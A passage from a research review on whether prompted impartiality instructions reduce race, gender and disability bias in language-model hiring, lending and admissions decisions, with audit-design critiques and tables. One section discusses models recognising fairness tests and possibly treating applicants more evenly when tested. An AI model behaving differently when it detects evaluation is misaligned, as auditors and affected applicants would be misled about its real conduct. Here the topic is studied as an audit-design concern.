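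The study also tested instructions. A request for gender neutrality left much of the bias in place, according to Bot Mutiny, and Carrasco Farré describes it as having almost no effect. But a request to favour women changed scores by more than 20%, so the models could respond to instructions about gender. The request for neutrality may have been harder to follow because it doesn't say which way to adjust. A model would have to raise women's scores for some jobs and lower them for others, so raising them for every job would reduce the bias in some cases and worsen it in others.

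Rozado also found that models chose women more often in professions with a larger share of women (a correlation of 0.48). Models still favoured women in all 70 professions, though the difference for carpenters could have been chance. In both studies, women did relatively better in jobs that many women already hold, but the studies differ on whether women are at a disadvantage in other jobs.

The wording of an advertisement can have a similar effect. Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 40 job advertisements, half with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and half with words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Six small models gave women lower recommendation scores for the "competitive" advertisements, and the "collaborative" ones partly reversed the penalty. The job titles also differed between the two sets, for example regional director in the first and patient care coordinator in the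 second, so the occupation may have affected the scores as much as the wording did.

Averages by race can also hide racial gaps that run in opposite directions for men and women. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an audit of more than 360,000 résumés in which leading models scored Black men lower and Black women higher. If an instruction is tested only on the overall difference between Black and White applicants, the test could miss both gaps.

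### Training, diversity cues and the form of the task

The most common explanation for the tilt in hiring is that companies train their models not to discriminate and the training overshoots. *JobFair* (2024), a test of gender bias in résumé scoring, calls this "overdebiasing". The best evidence for it comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared ten chat models with their versions from before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The advantages for women and Black candidates were about five times as large after post-training. Each pair shares the same underlying model, so something in post-training must have produced the increase.

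Much of the increase in the advantages for women and Black candidates may have come from the models starting to respond to the application at all, rather than from training against bias in particular. Before post-training, the models barely responded to qualifications either. Post-training made each qualification count between 3.4 and 4.5 times as much. Relative to qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by between a tenth and a half.

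Models chose disabled candidates less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability, and post-training made this penalty about two and a half times as large. Simple overshooting doesn't explain this pattern. Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in the published training data of one model family, Olmo 3. It contained 34% fewer safety examples advocating equality for disabled people than advocating gender equality, and 40% fewer than advocating racial equality. This gap may help explain the penalty, but the researchers didn't test that by retraining a model with more examples about disability.

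Gao and colleagues' figures give little support to another argument they make for a common cause in training, that models with a larger racial tilt tend to have a larger gender tilt. The correlation across the thirteen models is about 0.3, and without GPT-3.5-turbo it is close to zero. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, had by far the largest preference for women and no detectable racial gap.

Lending is a bigger problem for the training explanation. If post-training had given Llama-3.1-8B a general preference for Black people, that preference should have appeared in mortgage decisions too. Perhaps the training examples dealt more with jobs than with loans, but nobody has checked. Another possible reason is that mortgage prompts leave out much of what an underwriter would see. Wang and colleagues found that post-training introduced a small penalty for female, Black and disabled candidates when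 the résumé listed no work experience, and a similar penalty might apply to mortgage applicants.

Signs that the employer wants diversity may contribute to these preferences, but they don't seem to be necessary. Inclusive job advertisements raised the scores of non-White candidates in most of the models Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested. However, the prompt used by Gao and colleagues contained no diversity statement, only details such as the company's name and the job's title and location. To test whether GPT-3.5 was reacting to the racially diverse Texas school district named in their applications, Gaebler and colleagues substituted a mostly White district in West Virginia, and women and minorities still got higher scores.

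The gender gap Rozado found was clear when models chose between applicants and almost absent when they rated them. The form of the task can explain that difference, but not why the gap favoured women.

### Whether a gap favouring a disadvantaged group needs correcting

Gao and colleagues argue that a screening program that systematically favours either group fails a basic requirement of equal treatment. US law largely supports this view, since the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race or sex, including discrimination against White people or men. The scale of automated hiring strengthens the argument. Wang and colleagues point out that when people make the decisions, a minority of employers account for much of the discrimination, so a rejected applicant may be treated more fairly elsewhere. But models from different companies mostly favour the same groups, so the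 same applicants could be at a disadvantage wherever they apply.

On the other hand, someone could defend the gap as a counterweight to discrimination by people. In the review of field experiments that Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark, Black applicants got 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White ones. The models' preference for Black candidates is smaller, at about 8%. Applicants with equal résumés may also differ in ability, because one who had to overcome more obstacles to build the same record may be the stronger candidate. The models give women and Black candidates more credit for the same skills and experience, but Wang and colleagues leave open whether this reflects an accurate inference or a bias.

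The audits offer limited support for the counterweight argument. A preference meant to make up for exclusion should help women most where they are scarce, but models tend to favour them most in jobs that many women already hold. Such a preference should also help disabled applicants, who got 41% fewer positive responses from human employers, but the models penalise them too. An employer can state the aims of its diversity policy and take responsibility for the results, but it can't do this for a preference that it didn't choose and that may change with the next model or the wording of an advertisement.

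Whether such a gap is good policy is also a separate question from whether an instruction worked. "Ignore the applicant's race" rules out a racial advantage as clearly as a disadvantage. A model that still favours Black applicants after receiving that instruction has not followed it, even if the employer is content with the outcome. "Be fair" is less specific, and an auditor would first have to ask what the employer meant by it.

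Disability complicates this standard. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, so treating everyone identically doesn't fully satisfy it. Telling a model to ignore a disability might remove the penalty for disclosing one, but it might also lead the model to mark an applicant down for an employment gap that the disability would have explained.

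## What invented applicants can show about real ones

Nearly all the evidence on impartiality instructions comes from invented applicants, or from real files to which researchers attached a new name, race or neighbourhood. How well this evidence applies to real applicants depends on how closely these substitutes resemble them. Some doubts about the substitutes are decades old and began with field experiments on employers, while others apply only to language models.

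### What a name conveys besides race

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which people also inferred an applicant's social class and criminal record from distinctively Black names. First names can suggest age too, since they go in and out of fashion. A gap in outcomes between applicants named Emily and Lakisha might therefore partly reflect a preference for applicants who seem middle-class.

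Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, points out that US rules don't allow employers to make assumptions about an applicant's unseen traits based on race. A recruiter who infers poverty from race and rejects the applicant for it is therefore still discriminating under the law. The harder case is a recruiter who dislikes the name Lakisha but would have interviewed a Black applicant called Catherine. An audit that uses only distinctively Black names can't distinguish between these two recruiters.

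A model could obey "ignore the applicant's race" and still react to the social class that a name suggests, and the audit would record this as a failure of the instruction. Auditors can test for this by swapping one White name for another that suggests a different class.

In the mortgage audit by Bowen and colleagues, the approval gap was 1.3 points when names signaled race and 8.5 points when the applications stated it. Class can't have added much to the gap from names unless class and race had opposite effects.

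### A gap that depends on how good the applications are

Heckman and Siegelman made a more damaging argument in 1993, showing that a paired audit can find discrimination where there is none, or miss it where it exists, even when employers think the two groups are equally good on average.

Neumark sets out the argument with a simple model of hiring. A résumé shows some of an applicant's qualities and leaves others, such as reliability, for the employer to guess. The employer offers an interview if the visible and hidden qualities together exceed a cut-off. Suppose employers' guesses about the hidden part have the same average for both groups but vary more for White applicants. The chances of an interview are then

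White: Φ((*x* − *c*) / *σ*<sub>W</sub>)

Black: Φ((*x* + *γ* − *c*) / *σ*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *x* is the visible quality of the résumé, *c* is the cut-off, and each *σ* is the spread of the guesses for that group. *γ* is the penalty for being Black, which is zero if the employer doesn't discriminate and negative if it does. Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

The table uses the values from Neumark's simulations, with a cut-off of 0 and spreads of 1.5 for White applicants and 1 for Black applicants. The last two columns add an invented penalty of −0.5. Positive gaps favour White applicants.

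| Résumé quality | White | Black, no penalty | Gap (points) | Black, with penalty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25.2% | 15.9% | 9.4 | 6.7% | 18.6 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0 | 30.9% | 19.1 |
| 1 | 74.8% | 84.1% | −9.4 | 69.1% | 5.6 |
| 1.5 | 84.1% | 93.3% | −9.2 | 84.1% | 0.0 |
| 2 | 90.9% | 97.7% | −6.8 | 93.3% | −2.4 |

Without the penalty, an auditor who sent weak résumés would report discrimination against Black applicants, and one who sent strong résumés would report the reverse. A weak résumé succeeds only if the employer guesses that the applicant's hidden qualities are unusually good, which happens more often for the group with the wider spread, here white applicants. A strong résumé fails only if the employer guesses that they are very bad, which also happens more often for white applicants. With the penalty, the employer always discriminates against Black applicants,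 but an auditor who chose a résumé quality of 1.5 would find no gap.

Neumark's correction requires résumés of at least two quality levels. In the penalty columns, raising the quality from 0 to 1 moves the White rate from 50% to 74.8%, or 0.67 units along the bell curve, and the Black rate from 30.9% to 69.1%, or a full unit. If employers value the improvement equally in both groups, the spread must be 1.5 times as wide for White applicants. Once the auditor accounts for the spreads, the remaining difference between the groups is the penalty of −0.5.

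Bertrand and Mullainathan had sent stronger and weaker résumés, so Neumark could apply the correction to their data. A conventional estimate put the callback rate for Black names 3 percentage points lower. After the correction, the estimated penalty alone was between 5.4 and 8.6 points, depending on the specification, and a wider estimated spread for Black applicants offset part of it. The field experiment may therefore have understated discrimination. But the correction raised the standard error from about 0.6 points to about 4, and the two groups' spreads didn't differ detectably.

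In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to ten field experiments with suitable data. The findings from the four housing experiments held up. In the six labour-market experiments, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost significance or changed sign. Because the correction makes estimates less precise, some would have lost significance even if the originals were unbiased.

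It isn't known whether language models treat one group's hidden qualities as more variable than another's. If they do, an instruction could appear to work just by making a model stricter. Raising the cut-off by one unit has the same effect as lowering every résumé's quality by one. In the table's no-penalty columns, that would eliminate a 9.4-point gap in favour of Black applicants without changing how the model treats race. Impartiality instructions do alter strictness, as the legal wording did in the mortgage audit.

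Neumark's correction may also work poorly on models, because it assumes that a given qualification counts equally for both groups. Wang and colleagues found that models give women and Black candidates more credit for the same skills and experience. Under the correction, that extra credit would count as evidence of a narrower spread, when it could be a form of unequal treatment. An audit that varies several qualifications can partly test the assumption. If only the spreads differ, every qualification's effect should differ between the groups by the same ratio.

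A model auditor can guard against this problem more easily, by running weak, middling and strong applications through each prompt and checking whether the gap changes sign. Outcomes without a cut-off are also less vulnerable to it, so the interest-rate gap that Bowen and colleagues found is safer evidence than their approval gap.

### Whether race can change while everything else stays fixed

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that the basic idea of a paired audit is mistaken. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to see how New Yorkers treat a White man. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can swap the signs of race in this way, but denies that this produces the same person with a different race.

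The argument starts from the view that racial categories are products of history, including slavery, immigration law and segregated housing. On this view, a name or skin colour is only a sign of a person's place in the racial system that history produced, and that place affects what other facts about the person mean. For example, the same degree may have been harder for one applicant to get than for another. Two résumés that differ only in the name may therefore describe people who are not equally qualified, and treating them identically may be unfair.

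Many social scientists respond that they don't need to change anyone's race, only the decision-maker's perception of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask what that perception includes. If a Black name makes a recruiter suspect a criminal record, an auditor could add a line to every résumé ruling one out. The audit would then measure a narrower effect, because the auditor would have excluded that suspicion from the discrimination under study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this choice is a moral judgement, which researchers often present as a technical one. They want researchers to defend their assumptions about what race is and what treatment is just, though they don't reject empirical tests of discrimination.

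When Agarwal and colleagues moved mortgage applications between neighbourhoods, they kept area incomes similar. Their audit therefore largely leaves out any harm from lenders penalising poorer areas, although that may be one way segregation affects Black borrowers.

Defenders of audits can point to US law, which, like common measures of algorithmic fairness, uses a causal idea of discrimination (*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, 2025). In the employment case *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, discussed in a Phenomenal World essay (2019), the court asked whether the employer would have done the same to an employee of another race if everything else had been equal. The essay questions whether this test is the right moral standard, but the test is close to what a paired audit measures.

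The objection is also weaker against a test of whether a model follows an instruction. A model told to "ignore the applicant's race" should give the same answer whatever the race, and an audit can show whether it does. Kohler-Hausmann's argument applies to the further claim that a model that follows the instruction has treated applicants fairly.

### Decisions that leave little room for a gap

Gao and colleagues found a 2.1-point gap in GPT-3.5-turbo, the same size as the gap among human employers in the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. But the model accepted 91% of applicants, whereas *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the employers contacted only 23% to 25%. The employers' gap in log odds was therefore about 0.11, less than half the model's.

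The table shows how much a high acceptance rate can shrink a gap. The figures are for a hypothetical model that favours one group by 0.4 in log odds, about as much as Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black applicants in the Meta prompt. The last column shows how many pairs an auditor would need for the expected number of flips to reach six. With fewer than six flips, McNemar's test can't reach significance even if every flip favours the same group.

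| Less favoured group accepted | Favoured group accepted | Gap (points) | Pairs needed to expect six flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 9.9 | about 60 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 | about 200 |
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 | about 380 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 0.3 | about 1,800 |

Karvonen and Marks used 222 pairs for each model and instruction. Gemma-2's acceptance rate averaged 95% with the bare prompt. At that rate, a preference of this size would produce only three or four flips, so a near-zero gap is weak evidence of equal treatment.

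The same thing happens when acceptance rates are very low. A preference of 0.4 raises a 1% acceptance rate to about 1.5%. An auditor could easily miss that half-point gap, even though one group's chance of acceptance is about 50% higher than the other's.

Auditors can avoid the problem by recording probabilities or scores, or by choosing applications that the model accepts about half the time. Using these borderline applications also reduces the problem that Heckman and Siegelman identified. In the worked example, the unequal spreads had no effect at a quality of 0, so any gap there came from the penalty alone. But the gap will usually be larger on borderline cases than across an employer's whole pool of applicants.

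### Mistakes in the test questions

Errors in an audit's scenarios can also distort its results. Christian and Mazor checked the 70 scenarios from the Claude 2.0 audit, in which "yes" was meant to be good for the person concerned. In two of them it was bad for the person, because the decision was whether a telemarketing company should block a caller or whether to suspend someone's account permanently. A model that favoured women would answer "no" more often for women in these two scenarios, and the audit would count that as bias against them. If the model favoured women equally in all 70 scenarios, the two errors would reduce the average measured bias by about 6%.

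Other mistakes are harder to correct for. A scenario about counselling gave the gender to the therapist and the race to the patient. Some ages were absurd, such as 20 for a retired schoolteacher. Spelling mistakes were common and unevenly distributed. In a scenario about a documentary award, the version with a 30-year-old White man had no typing errors, while the version with a 30-year-old Native American woman had five. The people who checked the scenarios for Tamkin and colleagues saw only 29 of the 70.

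A language model wrote the different versions, so the audit measured that model's biases as well as Claude's. This could make an instruction look less effective than it was, since a model that ignored race might still respond to other differences between the versions.

Christian and Mazor instead used templates, which are also easier to check. They estimate that one researcher can check 70 templates in less than two hours, whereas few teams could read all 9,450 finished questions.

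### Whether a model recognises a fairness test

A model might recognise that it is being tested for fairness and treat applicants more evenly than it would in ordinary use. Auditors submit the versions of each application separately, so the model can't tell that another version exists. But it may recognise the test from a stated race, an unusually short prompt, or names such as Lakisha and Jamal, which probably appear in its training data in discussions of the 2004 experiment.

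No study appears to have directly tested whether models make different hiring or lending decisions when they recognize a test. The closest evidence comes from Karvonen and Marks, who found small gaps with a bare prompt and larger ones when the prompt included details about a real company. We would expect this if the bare prompt looked like a test. But the realistic prompt also made the models stricter and gave them company text to react to, and either could have widened the gaps even if the models never recognized a test.

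A better experiment would vary the prompt's realism while keeping the acceptance rate about the same, perhaps by adjusting the quality of the applications. Researchers could also take an employer's past requests to a model and change only the names. If the gap were larger in those requests than in an equally strict artificial test, recognition would become a more likely explanation.

An impartiality instruction could be a clue that the model is being tested, since it mentions discrimination. This would matter less if an employer used the same instruction in its real prompt, because the clue would be there too. The problem would be greater if the model behaved well only when given both the instruction and an artificial-looking application.

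### Four million real applications

Researchers rarely get to see how an automated screening system treats real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

Pymetrics had applicants play online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and planning ability. For each position, the company trained a program to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of other people in its database, and the program recommended applicants whose results resembled the employees'. Because Pymetrics did not use prompted language models, the findings can't show how often a language model discriminates or whether an instruction would help, but they do show what an audit of any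 screening system can miss.

Bommasani and colleagues used the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines. Under this rule, a position has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group selected most often, and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, the programs recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for White applicants, so the company passed.

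The result changed when the researchers examined positions separately. Among positions with enough applicants who had reported their race, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. Equal selection rates in those positions would have meant about 11,500 more recommendations for Black applicants and 29,300 more for Asian applicants.

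Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Pooling results across jobs would hide this pattern. In the real data, even grouping positions by broad occupation hid nearly all the adverse impact.

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so the researchers probably missed some affected positions. They also had no independent measure of how capable the applicants were. The figures therefore show unequal outcomes, but not whether equally capable applicants fared differently.

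A paired audit that swapped names would have found nothing wrong with these programs, because they judged game results and never used a name. Pymetrics had also tried to remove bias from each program before using it. This is a real example of the limitation Gaebler and colleagues described.

Looking at one decision at a time also hides what happens to people who apply repeatedly. Among applicants who tried for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than expected if the decisions were independent. However, when Bommasani and colleagues analysed the data from Kline, Rose and Walters, they found that rejections across different employers were close to independent. Employers that share a vendor may therefore reject the same people repeatedly, even if each employer's own audit looks acceptable.

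### When a person makes the final choice

An employer might reply that the model only makes recommendations and a recruiter decides. In a University of Washington experiment, 528 people screened applicants for 16 jobs, picking three out of five candidates at a time to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified men, two White and two from one other racial group. The fifth was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the purpose of the study.

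Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose White and non-White men at equal rates. When the recommendations moderately favoured either group, participants favoured it too. When the recommendations included candidates of only one race, participants still followed them about 90% of the time. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand reduced the bias by 13%.

The researchers simulated the recommendations to control how biased they were. Participants were recruited online and had no stake in the result, so experienced recruiters might be more sceptical. Participants also had little reason to overrule the advice, because the candidates were equally qualified. Still, the experiment suggests that employers can't rely on human review to correct a biased model. Participants chose evenly when the recommendations were neutral, so an instruction that made a model's recommendations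 more even could also improve the final decisions.

### What a passed audit allows an employer or lender to claim

A paired audit is more informative when a system fails than when it passes. If a model repeatedly gives the same application a worse answer under one group's names, the names are affecting its decisions, whatever the reason. If no gap appears, the audit may have been too small, used the wrong signal, or tested applications that were too strong or too weak.

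Suppose an employer tests 222 pairs, finds no gap, and sees 5% of decisions flip. The margin of error is about 3 points. If the model accepts a tenth of applicants, acceptance rates of 10% for White names and 7% for Black names would be within that margin. Their ratio is 0.7, below the four-fifths threshold. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 1,900 pairs.

With a large enough test, the employer could claim that changing the names on these applications, with this model and prompt, moved the acceptance rate by less than a stated amount. To claim that the names had no effect on individual decisions, it would also need to compare the decisions that flipped when the names changed with those that flipped when identical applications were rerun. Neither result would support advertising the system as "free of bias" or claiming that it selects Black and White applicants at similar rates.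 A lender that tested only names could not draw conclusions about the effect of neighbourhoods.

Employers can make the test more relevant by using applications they have already received. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, used past applications for teaching jobs. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes that study and recommends designing each audit around how the system is used.

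An employer also needs each group's selection rate among real applicants for each position, to see whether groups fare differently for reasons other than applicants' names. Calculating these rates requires applicants to report their race, which the employer has to keep out of the model's prompt.

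## Whether an instruction carries over to other models, wordings and decisions

An audit of an impartiality instruction covers particular models, prompts and applications, but an employer or lender who reads that the instruction worked will usually want to use it somewhere else. The instruction transfers if it keeps its effect there without any adjustment. If someone has to try six wordings before one works, the earlier success was little more than a starting point.

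An instruction to be impartial might keep working after one kind of change and fail after another. A lender might replace GPT-4 Turbo with a newer or cheaper model. Someone might edit the instruction or the prompt around it. The prompt might suggest an applicant's race through a name or neighbourhood instead of stating it. The model might be used for lending instead of hiring, or to set an interest rate instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. In practice, several of these changes usually happen together.

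An average over several models can hide opposite effects. Nguyen and Tan had two small models decide university admissions and told them that discrimination was illegal and unethical. The average bias score fell from 13.9 to 11.6, but Gemma's score rose from 13.5 to 23.1 while Llama's fell from 14.2 to almost zero. The score depends on how many applicants get a decision that varies with the race their name suggests. For Gemma, that share rose from about three in ten to about half. Llama's score fell because it admitted nearly everyone, which no university could do.

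Legal language worked best on Claude 2.0, less well on GPT-4 Turbo, and worst on Gemma. Of the six wordings Nguyen and Tan tried on Gemma, the one that called discrimination illegal produced the highest bias score in both admissions and hiring. The legal wording was not identical across the three models, so it may account for some of the difference in results.

### Two mortgage audits with opposite conclusions

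Bowen and colleagues concluded that a simple instruction can substantially reduce racial disparities in mortgage decisions, but Agarwal and colleagues concluded that instructions don't do so reliably. Both teams used real HMDA applications, set the temperature to zero and asked for an approval or a denial, so these choices can't explain the disagreement. The audits differed in at least six other ways.

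| | Bowen and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model given the instruction | GPT-4 Turbo, a commercial model | Four downloadable models with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Signal | Applicant's race, stated outright | Minority share of the area's population, with the area's relative income |
| Credit score | In every prompt | Absent |
| Applications | Real lenders had approved 92% | Real lenders had denied all of them |
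| Wording | "Use no bias", or a short legal sentence | Three longer texts |
| Placement | In the user's message, before each question | Once, in the system message, in a chat format most of the models were not trained on |

Wording probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because both teams tried an instruction that named the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It closed about 70% of the approval gap on GPT-4 Turbo. In the other audit, it closed about 14% of Llama-3.1's gap and slightly or substantially widened the gaps in the other three models.

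That wording may have done so little in the second audit because it forbids discrimination based on protected characteristics, and the signal there was a neighbourhood, which is not one of them. But the finance model still had a gap of 8.2 points under the explicit wording, which instructed the models to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics, so an unclear instruction can't explain that result.

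The choice of applications could explain why one gap seemed to close completely. GPT-4 Turbo approved nearly all the White applicants, so a small remaining effect of race would have been hard to detect. Interest rates have no such ceiling, and the instruction cut GPT-4 Turbo's interest rate gap by about 60%. The explicit wording cut Llama-3.1's denial gap by 53%. The best results of the two audits are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest, although no instruction reduced the gap nearly as much in the finance model or Qwen.

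The missing credit scores might also have made the neighbourhood harder to disregard, because the models had little else to base their decisions on. Neither team tested this, so it remains a guess.

The existing data can't separate these explanations. Every run by Agarwal and colleagues combined a small model, a neighbourhood signal, a missing credit score, a denied applicant and an instruction in the system message. Model size alone could therefore produce the same results as the chat format alone. Results differed among their four models when everything else was held fixed, but the four are about the same size, so they can't show whether a larger model would have done better.

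A researcher could start from Bowen and colleagues' setup and change one of the six features at a time. With 1,000 applications, two versions of each, and runs with and without the instruction, each setting would need 4,000 answers, so the original setup and six variations would need 28,000 in total. That design would miss failures that depend on a combination of features, such as an instruction that fails only when the model is small and the credit score is missing. Testing all 64 combinations would take 256,000 answers, slightly fewer than Agarwal and colleagues collected.

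### When the signal or the layout changes

Changing how a prompt indicates race can reverse a disparity, even without an instruction. Nguyen and Tan found that Gemma admitted 62% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants when names were the only sign of race, but 19% and 57% when the prompt stated the applicant's race. An instruction that worked by getting Gemma to admit more Black applicants would narrow the first gap and widen the second. Nguyen and Tan tested their instructions only on prompts that used names, so it isn't known how they would affect decisions when race is stated.

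The clues may also mean different things in different places. *Small Changes, Big Impact*, which used languages and hobbies as clues on Singaporean résumés, warns against assuming that either the clues or the disparities carry over to other countries.

Activation editing also has transfer problems. Nguyen and Tan built an edit from admissions decisions and applied it to hiring, where it cut Gemma's bias score from 7.3 to 2.7 and raised acceptances by only 4 points. Deleting a random part of the activations also cut the score, to 4.0, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with race.

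When the researchers presented the admissions profile as a bulleted list, the same edit reduced Gemma's acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. They attribute the failure to the new format. However, they also changed the university's admission rate in the prompt from 1% to 20%.

Nguyen and Tan had also searched for prompts on which each model treated the races differently, since they needed a bias to study. They adjusted the stated acceptance rates to keep the models from accepting or rejecting too many applicants. Because the balance depended on these adjustments, adding an instruction could easily upset it, which may be one reason the models so often accepted or rejected everyone when given an instruction.

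### The same instructions for jobs and news

In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) tested one set of instructions on two tasks. They gave three small models the histories of 300 real users of a job site and 300 of a news site, and asked for five recommendations per user. The prompt called the person "this user", or instead used a pronoun such as "her" or a role such as "a senior citizen".

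The researchers measured how much the recommendations for each group overlapped with those for "this user". The table shows the difference between the groups with the most and least overlap, so a lower number means more even treatment. The first figure is for the plain prompt, and the second is for a prompt with an instruction to be fair about gender or age, whichever the test varied.

| Model | Gender, jobs | Age, jobs | Gender, news |
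|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.061 → 0.180 | 0.571 → 0.360 | 0.223 → 0.195 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.077 → 0.027 | 0.504 → 0.191 | 0.138 → 0.091 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.106 → 0.080 | 0.354 → 0.293 | 0.035 → 0.083 |

The gender difference in job recommendations, averaged over the three models, rose slightly from 0.081 to 0.096, but it tripled in Gemma and fell by about two-thirds in Llama. The same instruction that made Gemma less even by gender made it more even by age.

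Rotar and colleagues also tried two other wordings, making nine combinations of model and wording. Eight of the nine reduced the age difference in job recommendations, but only two reduced the gender difference. Five combinations reduced the gender difference in news, but four of those did not reduce it in jobs. The exception was Llama with the wording that named gender.

Telling the model that it was an unbiased recommender was the least successful wording. It increased the gender difference in all three models for jobs and in two of them for news. The fair-lending examiner role in the mortgage audit also widened the gap in three of four models. Assigning an impartial role may work less well than saying what to ignore, although Rotar and colleagues note that an earlier study of other tasks found the opposite.

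These numbers have no margins of error, and some of the smaller changes could be chance. The age results are also hard to interpret, because a college student and a working professional may reasonably want different jobs. The measure can also make a bad result look fair: when the prompt mentioned age, the news recommendations had almost nothing in common with the neutral ones for any group, so the differences between groups were close to zero.

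In news recommendation, the instruction that named gender led the models to recommend more stories about women's sports and women's achievements when the prompt used "her", while the recommendations for "him" and "them" stayed much the same. Naming gender may have made the models more sensitive to it. An employer who writes "do not consider gender" could have the same problem with résumés that barely signal gender.

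### Promotions, layoffs and evictions

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, covers the widest range of decisions. Twenty models chose between two people in 24 scenarios. Being chosen was good for the person in half the scenarios, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and bad in the other half, such as a layoff or an eviction. Language models wrote the supporting documents, and each pair appeared twice, with the genders swapped.

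Models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when the outcome was good. The preference was significant in every such scenario except the two medical ones, emergency treatment and an organ transplant. When the outcome was bad, they chose the man only 51.3% of the time, and the difference was significant in just one scenario, where they more often blamed the man for a couple's conflict. If the models simply favoured women, they should have chosen the man for bad outcomes about as often as they chose the woman for good ones.

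Rozado removed the line stating each person's gender but did not test an instruction to be impartial. The share of women chosen for good outcomes fell only from 56.4% to 54.1%, probably because the names still indicated gender. In a parallel test of ethnicity, the models chose White candidates for good outcomes very slightly less often, and removing the ethnicity line eliminated that difference even though the names remained.

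Testing an instruction on decisions with different starting gaps, such as promotions and layoffs, can help show whether it removes a gender bias or adds an opposite bias that happens to cancel it. Suppose an instruction makes a model 6 points less likely to pick the woman, whatever the decision. Good outcomes would then be split almost evenly, and the instruction would look successful in an audit of promotions. But the share of women picked for bad outcomes would fall from 48.7% to about 43%, so men would bear 57% of the layoffs and evictions. An instruction that made the model ignore gender would produce an even split in both kinds of decision.

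Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, also found that disparities differed by decision when the method stayed the same. They tested four models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using names to signal race and gender. After statistical correction, consistent group differences remained only in hiring, where names suggesting White men got the lowest scores. These differences were small, at less than a third of the typical variation between repeated calls. An instruction could hardly have shown a benefit in lending or triage, because there was no consistent disparity to remove.

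They compared a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step with one that gave a procedural instruction of the same length but did not ask for reasoning. If both had the same effect, the reasoning couldn't be the cause. This kind of control would be valuable in tests of instructions.

### Which generations of models the tests cover

No published study appears to have tested an impartiality instruction on models released in late 2026. Most hiring and lending tests that compared decisions with and without such an instruction used models released between 2023 and 2025, from Claude 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many of these, especially in lending, were small models that companies would be unlikely to choose for such decisions now.

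*RupeeBias* is the most recent paper to test an instruction, and its nine models include Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models gave advice about pay and prices and did not judge applicants. The fairness sentence usually helped, but not in every model, so an employer can't assume that newer models will all respond to it the same way. The researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to an employer that leaves it on.

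Some more recent audits did not include an impartiality instruction. In one, Vohra and Ravikiran tested Claude Sonnet 5 and found no detectable gap between Black and White applicants in hiring, whether the model rated or ranked them.

When asked to classify the tasks it had been given, Sonnet 5 identified the undisguised versions as fairness tests 100% of the time, the disguised versions 48% of the time and single applications 10% of the time. This is a reason to test instructions on newer models with one application at a time, since an instruction that works in an obvious test may not work in ordinary use. However, these results don't show that recognising a test changed the model's decisions.

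### From hiring to lending and back

Suppose an instruction closed the racial gap when a model screened résumés. A lender can infer that the model responds to such instructions. Whether the instruction will also help with loans depends on how it closed the gap, which the hiring result may not show.

Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names in hiring but denied more applications from minority areas in lending. An instruction could close the hiring gap by making the model treat Black applicants less favourably, which might widen the lending gap. It could instead make the model ignore names, which would not stop it from using neighbourhoods in lending decisions. Or it could make the model disregard every indication of race in the file, which is what the lender needs. All three effects would look the same in an audit that reported only the hiring gap.

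The inference is stronger if the lender uses the same model, the loan files contain the same signal, and the original gap ran in the same direction. It is stronger still if the instruction moved individual hiring decisions closer to the blinded ones, since an opposing bias would be unlikely to do that. Even then, a hiring audit based on yes-or-no answers provides little evidence about interest rates or reasons for denial.

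Equal decisions may also have different causes in different models. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) studied three downloadable models making mortgage decisions, and suggests that different training methods may produce fair behaviour through different internal mechanisms. The paper says that its findings need separate testing in employment and other fields.

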